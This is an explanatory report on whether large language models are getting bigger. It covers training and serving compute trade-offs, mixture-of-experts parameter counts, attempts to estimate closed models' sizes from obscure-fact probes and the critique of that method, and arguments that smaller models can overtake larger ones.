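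GPT-5 looks like better evidence for the sceptics. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a smaller model and probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor. The explanation is a change in the balance between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

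Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million and $2 million would be enough. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had with competitors close behind. So GPT-5 shows that a better training method can improve a model more than extra size can, but not how well a larger model trained the same way would have performed.

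### Why a popular model should be smaller

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs about 2N operations to process a token for a customer, a third of what it needs to train on one. If customers use T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is about

6ND + 2NT

A smaller model needs more training text to reach the same loss, which makes D larger, but it uses less compute for every token in T. The table compares three models with the same predicted loss of 1.97 under the refitted Chinchilla formula. Compute is in units of 10^23 FLOP.

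| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Total if customers use 1 trillion tokens | Total at 10 trillion | Total at 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 20 | 146 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 15 | 78 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 19 | 20 | 23 | 59 |

The largest of the three models is close to the compute-optimal size and is the cheapest overall if few people use it. The model with 35 billion parameters is cheapest if it serves 10 trillion tokens, and the smallest is cheapest at 100 trillion, even though it costs more than three times as much to train as the largest. The calculation assumes that an operation costs the same in serving as in training and that the developer can find 16 trillion tokens of good text. The saving is also limited because, under this formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters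 could not reach the same loss with any amount of text.

This gives developers an ideal size, which depends on how many customers they expect. A larger model would still have a lower loss. If the developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the 16 trillion tokens, the predicted loss would be 1.93. The developer chooses 20 billion because the improvement isn't worth the cost of serving the larger model.

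### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model can be made larger without a proportional increase in the computation per token. Some of its layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore has a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which is the number of parameters it uses for any one token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active count, but the model still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters.

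Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so about 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total, are active.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed |
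| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | – | Reported |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | – | Estimate |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 4.7 | 2026 | 2.1 trillion | – | Elon Musk's statement |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
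| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | about 8 trillion | – | Industry estimates |

Whether models have grown since 2020 depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only those used for each token. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer per token. The French company Mistral raised its total from 675 billion in Large 3 to 1 trillion in Large 4, according to DonanımHaber's *Mistral Large 4 tanıtıldı*, while the number used per token rose only from 41 billion to 49 billion. The total matters more for the ideal-size argument, which concerns how much a model can memorise, because every expert can store something. By total parameters, the leading open models have grown several times over since 2024.

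Musk has disclosed a similar rise at his company, from 1.5 trillion parameters in Grok 4.5 to 2 trillion in Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion in Grok 4.7. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a Chinese report on his posts, includes his claim that the 2-trillion model is better than the 1.5-trillion one in every respect. This is weak evidence because he made the claim before the larger model had finished its initial training. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports his figure for Grok 4.7 and his acknowledgement that the model would be slightly slower to serve.

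Several developers are training or planning much larger models. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors the company was training a 2-trillion-parameter model and would later build one with 8 trillion. Mint's *ByteDance reportedly pre-trains 10-trillion-parameter AI* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance is training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. An analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* expects most leading Chinese models to have between 5 and 8 trillion parameters within a year.

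These plans show that developers don't expect an ideal size below several trillion parameters, though they could be wrong. In the People's Daily (人民日报) report *参数规模达2.8万亿，全球最大规模开源模型发布* (2026), a Moonshot manager says that more parameters raise the limit of what a model can do. 虎嗅网 adds a commercial reason. Companies now sell agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by searching, writing code and using other software, and a single weak skill can ruin the whole task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake is fatal, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks, while at 99.9% it finishes 90%. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single questions may therefore be worth paying for.

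Even these models would be small for their training data. The Standard cites a calculation in the Chinese media that a 2-trillion-parameter model needs 50 to 60 trillion training tokens. If each token carries about 3 bits of unpredictable information and each parameter can store 3.6 bits, the figure from Morris and colleagues, that text contains more than 20 times as much information as the model could memorise. An 8-trillion-parameter model trained on the same text could still memorise less than a fifth of it. These rates come from other models, including much smaller ones, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that developers can keep adding parameters for some time before they reach the conditions in which larger models did worse in the small experiments on repeated text.

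### Estimating hidden sizes from obscure facts

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the sizes of their latest models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer them from how many obscure facts each model can reproduce. A model can't derive the year a minor university opened the way it can derive the answer to an arithmetic problem, so it has to store that fact, which takes parameters.

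Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, from national capitals to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. He then tested open models whose sizes are public and fitted a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their total parameter count. The current version of the paper uses 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rise by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The line also gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score.

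The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread quickly online. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and published a critique identifying two serious problems. One was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, one question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, but Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica all have capes of that name.

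The other problem was in the scoring. A wrong answer subtracted a point, so small models that guessed a lot should have had negative scores on the harder levels. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zeros. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line, so a given gain in score implied a much larger gain in size. Ten extra percentage points meant about 4.8 times as many parameters with the zeros and about 2.3 times as many without them.

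After correcting both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. In their view, such a large change showed that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices, and they didn't offer the new figure as the model's true size. Li then revised the paper, removing 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The new estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

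Even that range may be too narrow, because only a few of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more. The method also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer when unsure. Li estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, and attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. These estimates therefore can't show whether a company has made its models larger or smaller.

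The results for open models are more reliable and bear more directly on the ideal-size argument. Knowledge of obscure facts kept rising with total size across the whole range. For mixtures of experts, total parameter count predicted scores better than active parameter count. Benjamin and Lawrence think the statistics exaggerate this difference because the active counts were all fairly similar. But they agree that a mixture with 600 billion total parameters stores about as much knowledge as a dense model of that size. The models also differed in their training data, so this isn't a controlled test of size. Still, if larger models were past an ideal size for storing facts, some sign of it should appear among the 93 models.

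### Small models that overtake older, larger ones

Sara Hooker, who led the machine-learning research lab Cohere for AI, has made the best-known case that size matters less than it used to. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her paper, reporting that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and that Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker found the same trend over two years of entries on a public leaderboard of open models. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only the test loss, and that results on practical tasks are much less regular.

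Hooker said in a 2025 talk, reported by the Toronto student newspaper The Varsity, that doubling compute now brings "a measly two percentage points" of performance. The refitted Chinchilla formula also predicts shrinking returns. If a rival has Chinchilla's compute budget, a developer with ten times as much can expect a loss about 0.05 lower. If both budgets are 100 times larger, the same tenfold advantage lowers the loss by only about 0.02, so customers may find it harder to notice the leader's advantage.

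In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there was strong market pressure towards smaller models because cost, rather than ability, was holding back many uses of AI. An agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, so the price of each call matters a great deal. They noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price, and that Meta had trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with about 20 times as much compute as the original Llama model of about that size. They compared model size to the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising in the 1970s largely because airlines cared more about saving fuel.

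Developers returned to larger models in 2026, so this pressure didn't settle the question of size, although mixtures of experts partly relieved it by keeping the number of active parameters low. Aircraft speeds are a good comparison for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Airlines could have flown faster but decided it wasn't worth it, and a developer may decide the same about building a larger model long before larger models get worse.

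Hooker's comparisons show that a large parameter count doesn't make a model good. But the small models in them are newer, so they had better data and training methods. Longer training alone probably can't explain why the small models did better. Under the refitted formula, even unlimited text would leave a model with 8 billion parameters at a loss of 1.99, which one with 180 billion could match after about 440 billion tokens. Testing whether size had become useless or harmful would require training a 180-billion-parameter model on Llama 3's data with Llama 3's methods. Saxena and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing models from the same family, and the larger one won about three quarters of the time.

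Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (IBTimes UK, November 2026), Musk calls Claude Opus 5.5 a "masterpiece" that his next model won't match. Even if both models' sizes were public, the difference in quality could come from almost any part of the training.

Li separates the effect of time from the effect of size and finds that how fast models of a given size improve depends on the skill. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of a given size improved by about 2 percentage points a month. At that rate, a small model can overtake a much larger one from two years earlier, as in Hooker's examples. On obscure facts, the improvement was about 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. If that rate is real, a model would need about ten years of progress to catch up with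 one ten times its size. Benjamin and Lawrence tested this result in several ways, and it held each time.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 how both trends could continue. He thinks current models are so large because training is wasteful. They memorise much of the internet, including facts nobody needs, and good examples of reasoning are mixed in with those facts. A model trained on ideal text could be far smaller, but people can't write enough of it. They need large models to produce it, so Karpathy expects models to grow before they can shrink. Each generation would write better training text for the next, until even a model the size of GPT-2 seemed very capable, though it might lack some knowledge of chemistry.

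Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models, and Kim and colleagues improved a small model with text from an ensemble. Li's results also fit Karpathy's exception for chemistry, since reasoning seems to compress well and facts don't. A small model could look up the facts it lacks. But in Karpathy's account, the small model is good enough because its training text is so good, which doesn't imply that a larger model trained on the same text would do worse.
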